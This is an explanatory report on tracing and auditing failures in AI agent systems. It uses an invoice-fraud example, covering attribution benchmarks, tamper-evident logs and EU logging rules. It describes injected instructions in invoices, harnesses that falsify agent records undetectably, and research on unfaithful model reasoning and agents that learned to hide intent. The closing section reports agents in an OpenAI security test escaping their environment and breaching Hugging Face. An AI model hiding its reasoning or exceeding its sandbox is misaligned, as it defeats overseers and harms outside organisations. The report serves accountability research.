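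Defenders of this approach can reply that whoever pays for the harm has a reason to look for its cause, and usually has the best access to the records. That incentive is stronger for large losses than for small ones. An airline that owes a customer 812 dollars has little reason to spend thousands finding out why its chatbot was wrong, even though the same fault may affect many customers who never complain.

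### Who answers for the invoice

Assigning the roles in the earlier table before the employee typed the instruction would not have released the company from any debt to the real supplier. If it owes the supplier 48,000 euros, it still has to pay, and it bears the loss unless it can recover the money from the forger, the bank or the extraction service.

Within the company, the head of accounts payable must explain why the agent could take bank details from an invoice. The ledger administrator answers for the missing check at step 5. The approver is not at fault, because the ledger sent no approval request. The employee does not answer for the overwrite either, because they had no say in the agent's permissions.

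These answers are the same whether someone forged the invoice, hid an instruction in it or sent a genuine one that the extraction service misread. The head of accounts payable therefore doesn't know whether to replace the service or look for a fraudster. But calling the supplier before any change of bank details would help in all three cases, and the head of accounts payable can require that the same afternoon.

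## How often can the step that caused a failure be found?

Someone has to find the step where the run went wrong before deciding whether to replace the extraction service or look for a fraudster. To measure how often people and language models can find that step, researchers use benchmarks of failed runs in which the decisive step is already marked. The person or model reads a trace without the mark and picks a step. Step accuracy is the share of traces in which the pick matches the marked step exactly, and agent accuracy is the share in which the person or model names the right agent or component.

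### What counts as the decisive step

Researchers disagree about which step to mark. In Who&When, the 2025 benchmark that many later studies use, it is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the task. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give a formal version that amounts to:

decisive step = the smallest i for which correcting step i makes the run succeed

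The steps after the correction may unfold differently from the original run.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use another definition for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

decisive step = the smallest t for which every feasible continuation after step t fails

The two definitions give different answers when a later step was supposed to catch the mistake. In an example from Chen and colleagues' TraceElephant, one agent invents a fact, and a verifier two steps later fails to notice. They attribute the failure to the verifier because the system could still have recovered until then. Correcting the invented fact would also have saved the task, so the earlier step is the decisive one under Who&When's definition. The annotation rules of *LongRCA Bench* explicitly exclude TraceElephant's answer,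 since they do not let a missed check replace the step that introduced the error.

The same thing can happen with the invoice. Suppose the extraction service misread a genuine invoice at step 3. Suppose also that the company had added a program just before step 8 to compare the account number with the one used for the supplier's last payment, and that this program let the payment through.

| Benchmark | Rule | Decisive step |
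|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Earliest step whose correction would have saved the task | Step 3, the misreading |
| TraceElephant | Point at which failure became inevitable | The failed check before step 8 |
| LongRCA Bench | Earliest decisive error that nobody repaired | Step 3, the misreading |

Both answers are useful, since whoever manages the extraction service needs to know about step 3 and whoever maintains the checking program needs to know why it failed. But a method that reliably finds misreadings would get this case wrong on TraceElephant, so the two benchmarks don't measure quite the same skill.

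TraceElephant's formula is also stricter than the rule its annotators follow. In the invoice run, an agent that sometimes stops to ask the employee might still do so at step 7, so the run could succeed until the payment leaves at step 8. Read literally, the formula would make step 8 decisive in almost any version of this run. The annotators avoid this by counting a later chance of recovery only if some component was responsible for checking.

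Both definitions also single out one step when causation is diffuse, meaning that no single step caused the failure. When the three invoice payments left too little money for wages, the step at fault is the first payment under Who&When's definition and the third under TraceElephant's.

When correcting any one of several steps would have made the run succeed, the choice of which step to blame is a matter of convention. Who&When chooses the earliest. In *DeFA*, a language model makes the final choice by comparing how directly each step explains the failure. The experts who labeled the Who&When failures also did not rerun the tasks, so their labels record what they believed would have happened after a correction.

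### How far people agree

Chen and colleagues had three annotators, each with at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems. They measured agreement in the first round with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators reached 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step. For example, if annotators who picked steps at random would disagree in 90% of comparisons, an alpha of 0.64 means the real annotators disagreed in 0.36 × 90%, or about 32%.

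Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.80 as the standard for firm conclusions and 0.67 as the minimum for tentative ones. By that convention, the component labels from the first round support tentative conclusions, but the step labels fall just below the minimum. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, which made the final labels more consistent, but three other experts might have settled on different steps.

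People agree less on longer traces, at least in the one large study of them. The 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* average 156 steps, and a typical annotation took 30 to 40 minutes. Two or three people annotated 294 of the runs, which gives 310 pairs of judgements. The two annotators named the same role in 66% of pairs and the same step in 40%.

When two annotators disagreed, the steps they chose were usually far apart. Allowing a difference of up to five steps raises the agreement only to 50%, and in 38% of pairs the choices were more than 20 steps apart. The median gap was zero steps when both annotators blamed the same role and 42 when they blamed different roles. They seem to have disagreed more about who was at fault than about exactly when the fault occurred.

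Experts later resolved these differences and removed 60 of 1,200 runs, partly because some remained ambiguous. The 40% is therefore not a ceiling on accuracy against the final labels, but a model whose answer differs from the label may still have chosen a step that a careful person would also choose.

People agree far more when the question is broader. In a study reported in *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators sorted failures on a software engineering benchmark into categories, such as a mistake by the agent or a defect in the task itself. They reached a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The best automated judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.83. This suggests that investigators of the invoice failure could more easily agree that the run contained a misreading than agree on whether step 3 or step 5 was decisive.

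### How well recent models do

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested recent models on the Who&When benchmark. The models received no training on the task. Zheng and colleagues give average lengths of 9 steps for one of the benchmark's two parts and 29 for the other.

| Model | Step accuracy, short traces | Step accuracy, long traces | Agent accuracy, short traces | Agent accuracy, long traces |
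|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 67% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 62% | 79% |
| Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% | 57% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 65% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 62% | 57% |

Every model found the right step less often in the long traces, by 7 to 26 percentage points. This comparison can't establish that length caused the drop.

The test sets were small. The percentages are consistent with about 63 short traces and 28 long ones, with Opus 5 finding the right step in 32 of the short traces and 10 of the long ones. The 95% confidence intervals would then be roughly 39% to 63% and 21% to 54%, so a gap this large could easily be due to chance. All five models did worse on the long traces, but they were tested on the same traces, so a few unusually hard cases among the 28 would have lowered every score.

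The short and long traces also come from different systems. The short ones are from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, and the long ones are from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team. Any difference in how these systems fail or write their logs would look like an effect of length.

The lengths of the traces are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 28.8 model calls in the long traces, which matches Zheng and colleagues' 29. The original log has more entries because it splits the choice of the next agent into several steps. Liao and colleagues divided the same 58 traces into groups that imply an average of 42 to 60 recorded steps.

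Finally, a guess is less likely to be right when there are more steps to choose from. According to Liao and colleagues, random choice finds the right step in 19.1% of the short traces and 4.2% of the long ones. One way to allow for this is to calculate how much of the distance between chance and a perfect score a model covers:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

With this adjustment, Opus 5's figures are 39% on the short traces and 33% on the long ones, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 6. The adjusted figures are approximate because the chance rates are for the whole benchmark rather than the traces Zheng and colleagues used.

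Opus 5's agent accuracy rose from 67% to 82%, and chance doesn't explain the rise, because random guesses name the right agent less often in the long traces (12% against 29%). A better explanation may be that failures in a fixed team tend to involve the same few members. In TraceElephant, components that deal with websites, files and other outside systems caused roughly half of the failures. A model that favors such components can often name the right one without finding the error. In *LongRCA Bench*, always naming the most common role for each source of tasks would be right 40% of the time, while the best method reached 51%.

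### What fuller traces and replay add

Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not everything it read. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its 184 traces, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the logs. Their dataset, TraceElephant, therefore includes the full input to each step and information about the task and the system. It has 220 failures from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single-agent system for software tasks. Chen and colleagues also kept the systems in a form that investigators could rerun.

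A language model browsed each trace, opening individual steps as needed. The main tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, with access to the correct answer to the task.

| What the model could use | Step accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 17% | 54% |
| Full trace | 30% | 66% |
| Full trace and replay | 33% | 67% |

This comparison is stronger evidence than the one between short and long traces, because the failures and the model stay the same and only the available information changes. The full trace nearly doubled step accuracy but had a smaller effect on agent accuracy, presumably because the outputs already show what each component does.

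Replay added much less, at 3 percentage points, or about seven of the 220 traces. The method picked up to three suspect steps, reran the task as far as each one, changed the input to steer the agent away from the error, and checked the next three steps. Chen and colleagues did not run the task to the end because many of the tasks would have failed anyway for other reasons, and because random variation grows as a rerun continues. Their test therefore shows whether a correction improves the agent's behaviour for a few steps, but not whether it would have made the task succeed. A full replay might add more, but it would take far more resources, as described earlier.

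Without the correct answer to the task, GPT-4o's accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure fell to 26% with the full trace and 28% with replay. An investigator of the invoice run would usually have the correct answer, because the supplier can tell the company the right account number.

### Specialised methods

A specialised method divides the investigation into stages instead of asking a model for the answer directly. EMFA, which Liao and colleagues developed, works like this:

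1. It finds the step at which the failure becomes visible, such as the final wrong answer.
2. It maps which steps used information from which others.
3. It traces that information back from the failure, then forward again to mark where an error entered, spread or was put right.
4. It looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress.
5. It selects up to four suspects and asks a language model whether correcting each one would have saved the task.

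The last stage is a prediction and involves no rerun. Liao and colleagues compared EMFA with other methods on Who&When, none of which received the correct answers. These are the step accuracies:

| Method | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Prompting with the whole trace | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Prompting one step at a time | 17.8% | 6.9% |
| CHIEF (a graph-based method) | 45.6% | 29.3% |
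| EMFA | 50.0% | 32.8% |

EMFA used GPT-4o, and some of the figures for other methods come from those methods' own papers. The gap between plain prompting and the two structured methods is large, but CHIEF and EMFA differ by only 3.5 points on the long traces, which is two traces out of 58.

Structure seems to matter, because EMFA got worse when Liao and colleagues removed parts of it. Removing the search for loops lowered its accuracy on the short traces from 50% to 33%, and removing error tracing lowered its accuracy on the long traces to 2%.

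Newer models have achieved much of the same improvement without EMFA. With plain prompting, GPT-4o did no better than chance on the short traces, while Opus 5 scored 51% on the subset that Zheng and colleagues used, close to EMFA's 50%. The two tests used different prompts and numbers of traces, so the scores can't establish which approach is better. Combining EMFA with a model like Opus 5 would be a natural next step, but a newer model may not improve the results. Three open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did worse than GPT-4o when Liao and colleagues used them in EMFA. EMFA's rules for distinguishing, for example, a bad plan from bad execution may suit one model or one benchmark's way of assigning blame.

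*LongRCA Bench* is a harder test. Its method, RCTA, summarises a long trace in segments, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps and adds the instructions that preceded them. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RCTA found the right step in 24% of the 1,140 traces, compared with 13% for the best of five other methods. On a subset of 200 traces, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right step 17% of the time when it read the whole trace at once and 30% of the time with RCTA.

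The same method can also give different answers about the same failure. In three runs of RCTA on 30 traces, step accuracy was 27%, 30% and 43%, and any two runs chose the same step only 50% to 57% of the time. A company that asks a model which step went wrong should therefore ask several times and note how often the answer changes.

### Classifiers trained on marked steps

A model that scores low may still have the relevant information. Zheng and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that take as input a model's internal activity while it processes a trace. They trained the probes on traces with the decisive step marked, then used them to predict the decisive step in new traces. They tested seven small models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

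The probes beat every prompting method for all seven models, on both short and long traces. For Qwen 7B, the best prompt scored 14% on the short traces and 7% on the long ones, while the probe scored 48% and 29%. On the short traces, this small model's probe did almost as well as Opus 5 did by answering in words.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information that doesn't appear in their answers. They also tried to make this information affect the answers by strengthening the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the decisive step and the parts that produce the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's step accuracy to 30% on the short traces and 11% on the long ones. Both techniques require access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through a hosted service can't apply them itself.

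The gap may also have another explanation. The probes learned from marked examples and the prompted models did not, so the probes may have picked up regularities in the benchmark, such as which kinds of step its annotators tend to mark. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how often such regularities can identify the right step. Its classifier uses no language model and compares steps by the words and fragments of words they contain. On 126 natural failures that match the short part of Who&When in number and length, it found the right step 37% of the time, while the probes scored between 37% and 48% on the short traces. The comparison is rough because the training and test sets differ, but it suggests that much of the probes' advantage may come from the marked examples.

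The same classifier's results show how much accuracy depends on where the errors come from. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, uses errors that its developers inserted. They replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, introduced an error and, according to *ReCast* (2026), kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure. The marks therefore have a firmer basis than an expert's opinion, because the developers know what they changed and saw the outcome change.

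Duan and colleagues' classifier found the inserted error in 91% of the 6,257 text traces in *Who&When Pro*. The same method scored 27% on TraceElephant's natural failures after training on other TraceElephant traces. Part of the difference is that the *Who&When Pro* traces have about six candidate steps on average, against 27 in TraceElephant. But inserted errors may also be easier to recognise. The classifier still found 87% of them when Duan and colleagues masked the words that carry the content, which suggests that it relied largely on form. On agent systems it had not trained on, its overall accuracy was 49%, the same as always choosing the last step.

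A short list may be more useful to an investigator than a single answer. On the 126 natural failures, the classifier's top three included the right step in 78% of traces, compared with 35% for random choice. The company could then use its reruns to test three steps instead of nine.

### How to isolate the effect of length

Studies give mixed evidence about why long traces are harder. *LongRCA Bench* groups its traces by length. RCTA found the right step in 35% of traces with up to 63 steps and 19% of those with 64 to 129, but 24% of those with more than 220. The groups contain different kinds of task, so the figures don't show how lengthening a particular trace would affect accuracy.

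The distance between the error and the end of the run had no consistent effect either. In one source of tasks, all six methods did best when that distance was in the middle of the range. The amount of text was more clearly associated with accuracy in two of the sources, where every method did worse on the group with the most text than on the group with the least. In TraceElephant, the position of the decisive step made little difference for two systems but a large difference for Magentic-One, where accuracy was 8% when the step fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third.

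To isolate length, researchers would have to put the same error into traces that differ only in length. The method behind *Who&When Pro* offers a starting point:

1. Take a successful run in which an agent pays one invoice, and insert a false account number at step 5.
2. Rerun the task many times with and without the false number, to confirm that it causes the failure and to measure how often.
3. Make longer versions by adding genuine work on unrelated invoices, so that the trace has 8, 30 or 100 steps. Place this work before the error in some versions and after it in others.
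4. Give each version to the same model several times, and ask it to choose among the same eight steps.

The fixed list of eight steps would keep the chance of guessing correctly at one in eight, whatever the length. Comparing long and short records of the same steps would show whether the number of steps or the amount of text matters more. Inserted errors may be unusually easy to spot, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with natural failures whose decisive step several annotators identified independently.

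Reliably detecting a fall from 51% to 36% would take about 170 traces of each length, by the formula used earlier for reruns, which is more than Zheng and colleagues had. Comparing versions of the same trace could reduce that number.

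## Can the record be complete and trusted?

The benchmarks in the previous section rely on the record being complete and accurate, but someone investigating the 48,000 euro payment can't assume it is, because the company's own software wrote it. Checking authority, tracing data and replaying the run all depend on that record. Naming an owner in advance is the only method that works without it, and even the owner needs the record to find out what to repair.

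### What the record has to contain

Nian and colleagues set five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action:

| Condition | What the record needs | How the invoice log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Each relevant action, in enough detail to reconstruct it | It notes a change of bank details but omits both account numbers |
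| Lifecycle coverage | Retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs | It omits the switch to a backup extraction service |
| Policy checkability | Every field that the company's rules depend on | It has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | The full chain from the user to whatever acted | It names the payment gateway but not the employee |
| Evidence integrity | Protection against later changes | An administrator can edit it unnoticed |

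A log can meet one condition and fail another. Nian and colleagues split the first condition itself into two measures. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is the share of necessary fields that are kept for each one. A log that lists all eight calls of the invoice run without their arguments has perfect coverage and very low fidelity. Missing inputs can make attribution less accurate. In the TraceElephant test, access to each step's full input nearly doubled a model's accuracy at finding the decisive step.

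### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the company requires a second person to approve every change of bank details. An auditor checking the log may find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log doesn't have enough information to tell. Nian and colleagues write the third result as ⊥ and call it undecidable.

Let F be the set of fields the rule needs, such as the supplier, the new account number and the approver. Let R be the set of fields that the auditor can recover from all the entries that bear on the rule. The auditor can decide the rule only if R contains everything in F. It follows that

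if any field in F is missing from R, the verdict is ⊥

If the log format has no field for the approver, the auditor can't tell whether a colleague approved step 5 or any other change of bank details that year. Nor can the auditor check compliance with any other rule about approvals, such as one that forbids employees to approve their own requests. Nian and colleagues admit that the result is not deep, but it means a company has to know its rules before it designs its log.

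The proof assumes that checking a rule always requires all its fields, which is slightly too strict. If the rule also banned changes outside office hours, a timestamp of 3 a.m. would establish a violation even if the record had no approval field.

Companies usually make broad claims, such as "a person approves every change of bank details". In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that nobody can check such a claim until the company specifies the exact policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

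The claim that every change was approved is much easier to refute than to support. One change with no matching approval refutes it, provided the approval log is complete for the period. To support it, the auditor needs an approval for every change and evidence that every change was recorded. If part of the approval log is lost, a missing approval doesn't refute the claim, because the approval may have been in the lost part. Zhao would report that case as undecidable and treat the lost log as a separate failing.

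### How tamper-evident logging works

A log is tamper-evident if an auditor can detect any later change to it. Such logs rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. In practice, nobody can find different data with the same hash. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), the idea of linking records by their hashes goes back to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents.

For the invoice run, the procedure would be:

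1. The harness writes the first entry, e₁, and computes its hash, h₁ = H(e₁).
2. For each later entry, it joins the previous hash to the new entry and hashes the two together: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).
3. It signs each hash with a secret key.
4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the company, who keeps it as a checkpoint.
5. An auditor later recomputes all the hashes and compares them with the signed ones and the checkpoint.

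If someone changes the account number in entry 5, h₅ changes, and so do h₆, h₇ and h₈. Anyone who holds the signing key could recompute those four hashes and sign them again. The forged chain would then be consistent, but it would not match the checkpoint.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, design a log for cases where nobody trusts the party that keeps it. They point out that the log keeper can alter an entry without being caught if it knows that nobody will check, so the protection works only with frequent audits. A dishonest log keeper could also show different histories to different auditors, so the auditors have to compare the signed hashes they receive.

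Auditing a simple chain is slow because the auditor has to process every entry between two checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree instead. The entries are at the bottom, and each point above them holds the hash of the two points below it. To prove that an entry is in the log, the log keeper supplies roughly one hash per level. For a log of 80 million events, this cuts the proof from 800 megabytes to 3 kilobytes.

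None of this shows that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness recorded everything. If the extraction service misread the invoice, the log preserves the wrong number. If the harness never recorded the timeout at step 3, it computed the hashes without that event, and the chain has no gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Nian and colleagues note that signing an old log doesn't help either, because someone may have changed it before the signature.

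### Logs that were false from the start

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this limit by adding a hash chain to the record of aider, a coding agent, and making aider's harness falsify that record during the run. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check.

Records can be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Gaps of this kind, or from one similar cause, affected 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. They were much rarer elsewhere. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from five harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

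Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether each copy was genuine.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Genuine copies called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

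A more capable model might do better, but a clean omission leaves nothing in the record for it to notice.

The remedy is a second record that the harness doesn't write. Dai and colleagues used one logger between the harness and the model, and another to record which programs ran and which files changed. They compared these outside logs with the harness's record. Anything that appeared only in the outside logs had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything that appeared only in the harness's record had been fabricated or rewritten.

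With rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Before fixing the rules, the researchers had tested them on an earlier set, where they flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. The researchers reduced this to one by adding exemptions, partly after reading those records. The tests covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes.

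For the invoice run, the company probably already has several outside records. The mail server logs the messages, the ledger logs its own changes, and the bank logs the payment. If the ledger shows four changes of bank details and the agent's log shows three, the company knows that the agent's log doesn't account for one of them. The log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the agent's account.

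It matters who controls the second record because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log kept within the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator. Dai and colleagues checked their log against copies held by the model's provider, and all 708 model calls matched exactly. The next section covers the difficulties of using records that other organisations hold.

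A second record also can't correct false information from the source. The mail server, the ledger and the bank would all show the same forged account number, because each would accurately record what it received.

### How close current systems are

Dai and colleagues used a language model to review sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. A second model from another company also found none. Wang and colleagues likewise found little reporting of tamper-evident traces in the 71 works they surveyed.

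Nian and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence about the gap and how to close it, all from tools that they or their co-workers built. They did not fully audit any deployed system.

The first tool scanned the code of six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without validating it. These findings are only indirect evidence of poor auditability, because a project could log every call perfectly and still accept dangerous input.

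The count may also include many false alarms. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, it automatically classified 615 of its 680 findings as probably false. Most of the 615 arose because OpenClaw trusts its add-ons by design, so the same rate may not apply to the other six projects. The result is still a reason not to treat 617 as a count of real flaws.

Better evidence comes from Aegis, a checking layer between the model and its tools. Aegis intercepts each call, compares it with the company's policies, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained entry with the call's full arguments and result. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call, which would add less than a tenth of a second to the eight-step invoice run. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless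 calls.

This shows that detailed records are practical to keep, but Aegis recorded which program made a call more reliably than it recorded the chain of principals behind the call. For step 8, its log would identify the payment gateway but might not lead back to the employee. Delegation tokens could supply that chain if every program passed them on.

The third tool deals with text that no longer has its log, such as a report copied into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes the method, which resembles a watermark. Each agent's software slightly shifts the model's choice of words according to a secret key, and an auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each passage.

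In one test, the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs. Three methods of analysis then identified the agent responsible for the failure in 22% to 24% of cases with the signals, and in 0% to 4% without them. Scores near zero are unsurprising when the transcript contains no names to choose from, so intact transcripts are a fairer comparison. The methods reached 33% to 54% on those, which means the signals restored roughly half of the accuracy lost when the names were removed.

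The signals helped less with finding the decisive step, where accuracy was 4% to 15% with them and 3% to 10% without them. They also require every agent to cooperate, and heavy rewriting erases them. They would add nothing in the invoice run, because only one agent took part.

### Common formats for traces

Records from different systems are easier to combine if they use the same format. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, represents a run as spans, each a timed operation with a link to the operation that started it. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to fields such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens used. The conventions make recording the text of prompts and replies optional because it may be sensitive, so the account numbers could be missing from the records of a company that keeps the default settings. The links between spans show which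 operation started another, but not which data each operation used.

W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the body that sets standards for the web, describes where things came from. It has entities (such as a document), activities (such as a change to the ledger) and agents. In PROV, an agent is anyone or anything that bears responsibility for an activity, so the employee counts as well as the software. Step 5 might look like this:

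```text
overwrite         used               extraction-reply
new-ledger-entry  wasGeneratedBy     overwrite
new-ledger-entry  wasDerivedFrom     extraction-reply
overwrite         wasAssociatedWith  invoice-agent
invoice-agent     actedOnBehalfOf    finance-employee
```

So one format can record both where the account number came from and the chain of authority. PROV-AGENT, proposed in 2025, extends PROV to cover the prompts, model calls and tools of AI agents.

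A format provides a place for such links but doesn't make them correct. Some program has to link the new entry to the extraction reply, and that link may be a guess. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) keep the original record separate from inferred links. Their software copies the agent's transcript unchanged, and a language model then adds links between claims and evidence, so a reviewer can always trace an inferred link back to the transcript. *LEDGER* uses the full transcript because notifications from the agent's software may miss some tool calls.

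Standards for agents can also omit essential fields. Zhao examined a September 2026 IETF draft on managing agents' identities. The draft lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, including the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log that met this minimum could record step 5 as a change of bank details without the new account number. It would then be impossible to tell from the log whether the change broke a rule about which account numbers are acceptable.

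### The model's stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but researchers have found that this text often omits what influenced the model. Suppose the text before step 5 reads, "The supplier has changed banks, so I should update the ledger." This gives a reason for the step, which access logs don't record, but it may leave out something else that influenced the model.

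In the usual test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to one of the answers. If the model changes its answer to match, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises 2025 experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which the rate at which reasoning models acknowledged hints they had used was often below 20%. In the invoice case, a hidden instruction could cause the overwrite while the reasoning mentions only a change of bank.

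The written reasoning can also be invented. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, and found that it sometimes wrote a plausible chain of reasons for an answer it had reached in a different way. The paper also notes that agents under too much training pressure learned to misbehave without revealing their intent in their reasoning. Training a model to write acceptable reasoning may therefore make that reasoning less reliable as evidence.

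Other findings are more favourable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task, although a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. A model can follow a hint without written reasoning, so the hint tests may understate how faithful reasoning is in most real work. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also cites a finding that internal reasoning may be more faithful than the explanation shown to users, which is a reason to log the original reasoning where the provider makes it available.

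By this standard, the reasoning at step 5 is weak evidence, because copying an account number from an invoice is easy enough that the agent could do it without written reasoning. Its written reasoning would be more informative if it had to reconcile forty invoices with a bank statement, because it would probably need that reasoning to complete the task.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) states the requirement precisely. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning:

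prompt → reasoning → answer

When a model's written reasoning is unfaithful, the prompt also affects the answer directly, and at least some of the text plays no part in producing it. The reasoning may fully justify the answer even if the model never used it, so a convincing explanation isn't enough to show how the model reached the answer.

An investigator can test an agent's stated reason by changing the factor the agent called decisive. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, describes this method. If the agent's reasoning at step 5 cited the match between the supplier's name on the invoice and in the ledger, the investigator changes the name on the invoice and reruns the step several times. If the agent still overwrites the account just as often, the match did not lead to the overwrite. Stated reasons help the investigator choose which experiment to run first.

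### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The fuller text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes for these records: identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after release, and monitoring its operation.

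The duty does not apply yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the rules to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An agent that pays supplier invoices probably falls outside both lists.

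Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for some financial errors. A log kept only that long could already be gone when a company discovered a false account number at its annual audit.

Zhao points out that Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Technical standards may add detail. In September, an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval.

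### Full logs and privacy

To rerun step 5, an investigator needs everything the model had in its context, including forty subject lines from an employee's mailbox. Most have nothing to do with the invoice, and some may be private. European data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it.

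Zhao recommends that a second record contain only the fields needed for the verdict. For a change of bank details, these might be the supplier, the old and new account numbers, the source document and the approval. These fields are enough to check whether the rule was followed and to find the invoice, but not to replay the model's decision.

Encryption lets a company keep more data without revealing all of it. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of each entry by default and lets the operator disclose entries individually. A company can also keep the records private and deposit only their hashes outside the company, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes. If a hashed value is short, such as an account number, anyone with a list of possible values could hash each one and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

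Deletion is hard to combine with tamper evidence. Tallam warns that removing old entries from a hash chain can make the rest impossible to verify unless the company keeps proofs for the deleted ones. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets the log keeper delete entries under an agreed rule and prove that it removed nothing else. An auditor can then confirm that the deletion followed the rule but can no longer read the deleted entries.

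A company could therefore keep the full context for as long as someone might dispute a payment, then delete it and keep only the account numbers, their sources and the approvals. If someone discovered a false number after that, the company could still trace it to the invoice but could no longer test explanations for why the agent had accepted it.

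## What happens when the chain crosses organisations?

A company can decide how long to keep its own records, but it can't control what its extraction service, its bank or an unrelated website keeps. When its agent acts on another organisation's systems, the company has the instruction and the model's reasoning, while the other organisation has the evidence of any damage, so neither may be able to explain the outcome alone.

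The best-documented example is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, mentioned earlier. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software weaknesses. Agents running on those models left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not told them to, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were.

### Two investigations of one intrusion

The technical report from OpenAI and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supply most of this timeline:

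| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff trace suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test and let it continue | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet | |
| 11–13 July | The test continues | Agents enter production systems; staff detect the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16 July | | Discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | |
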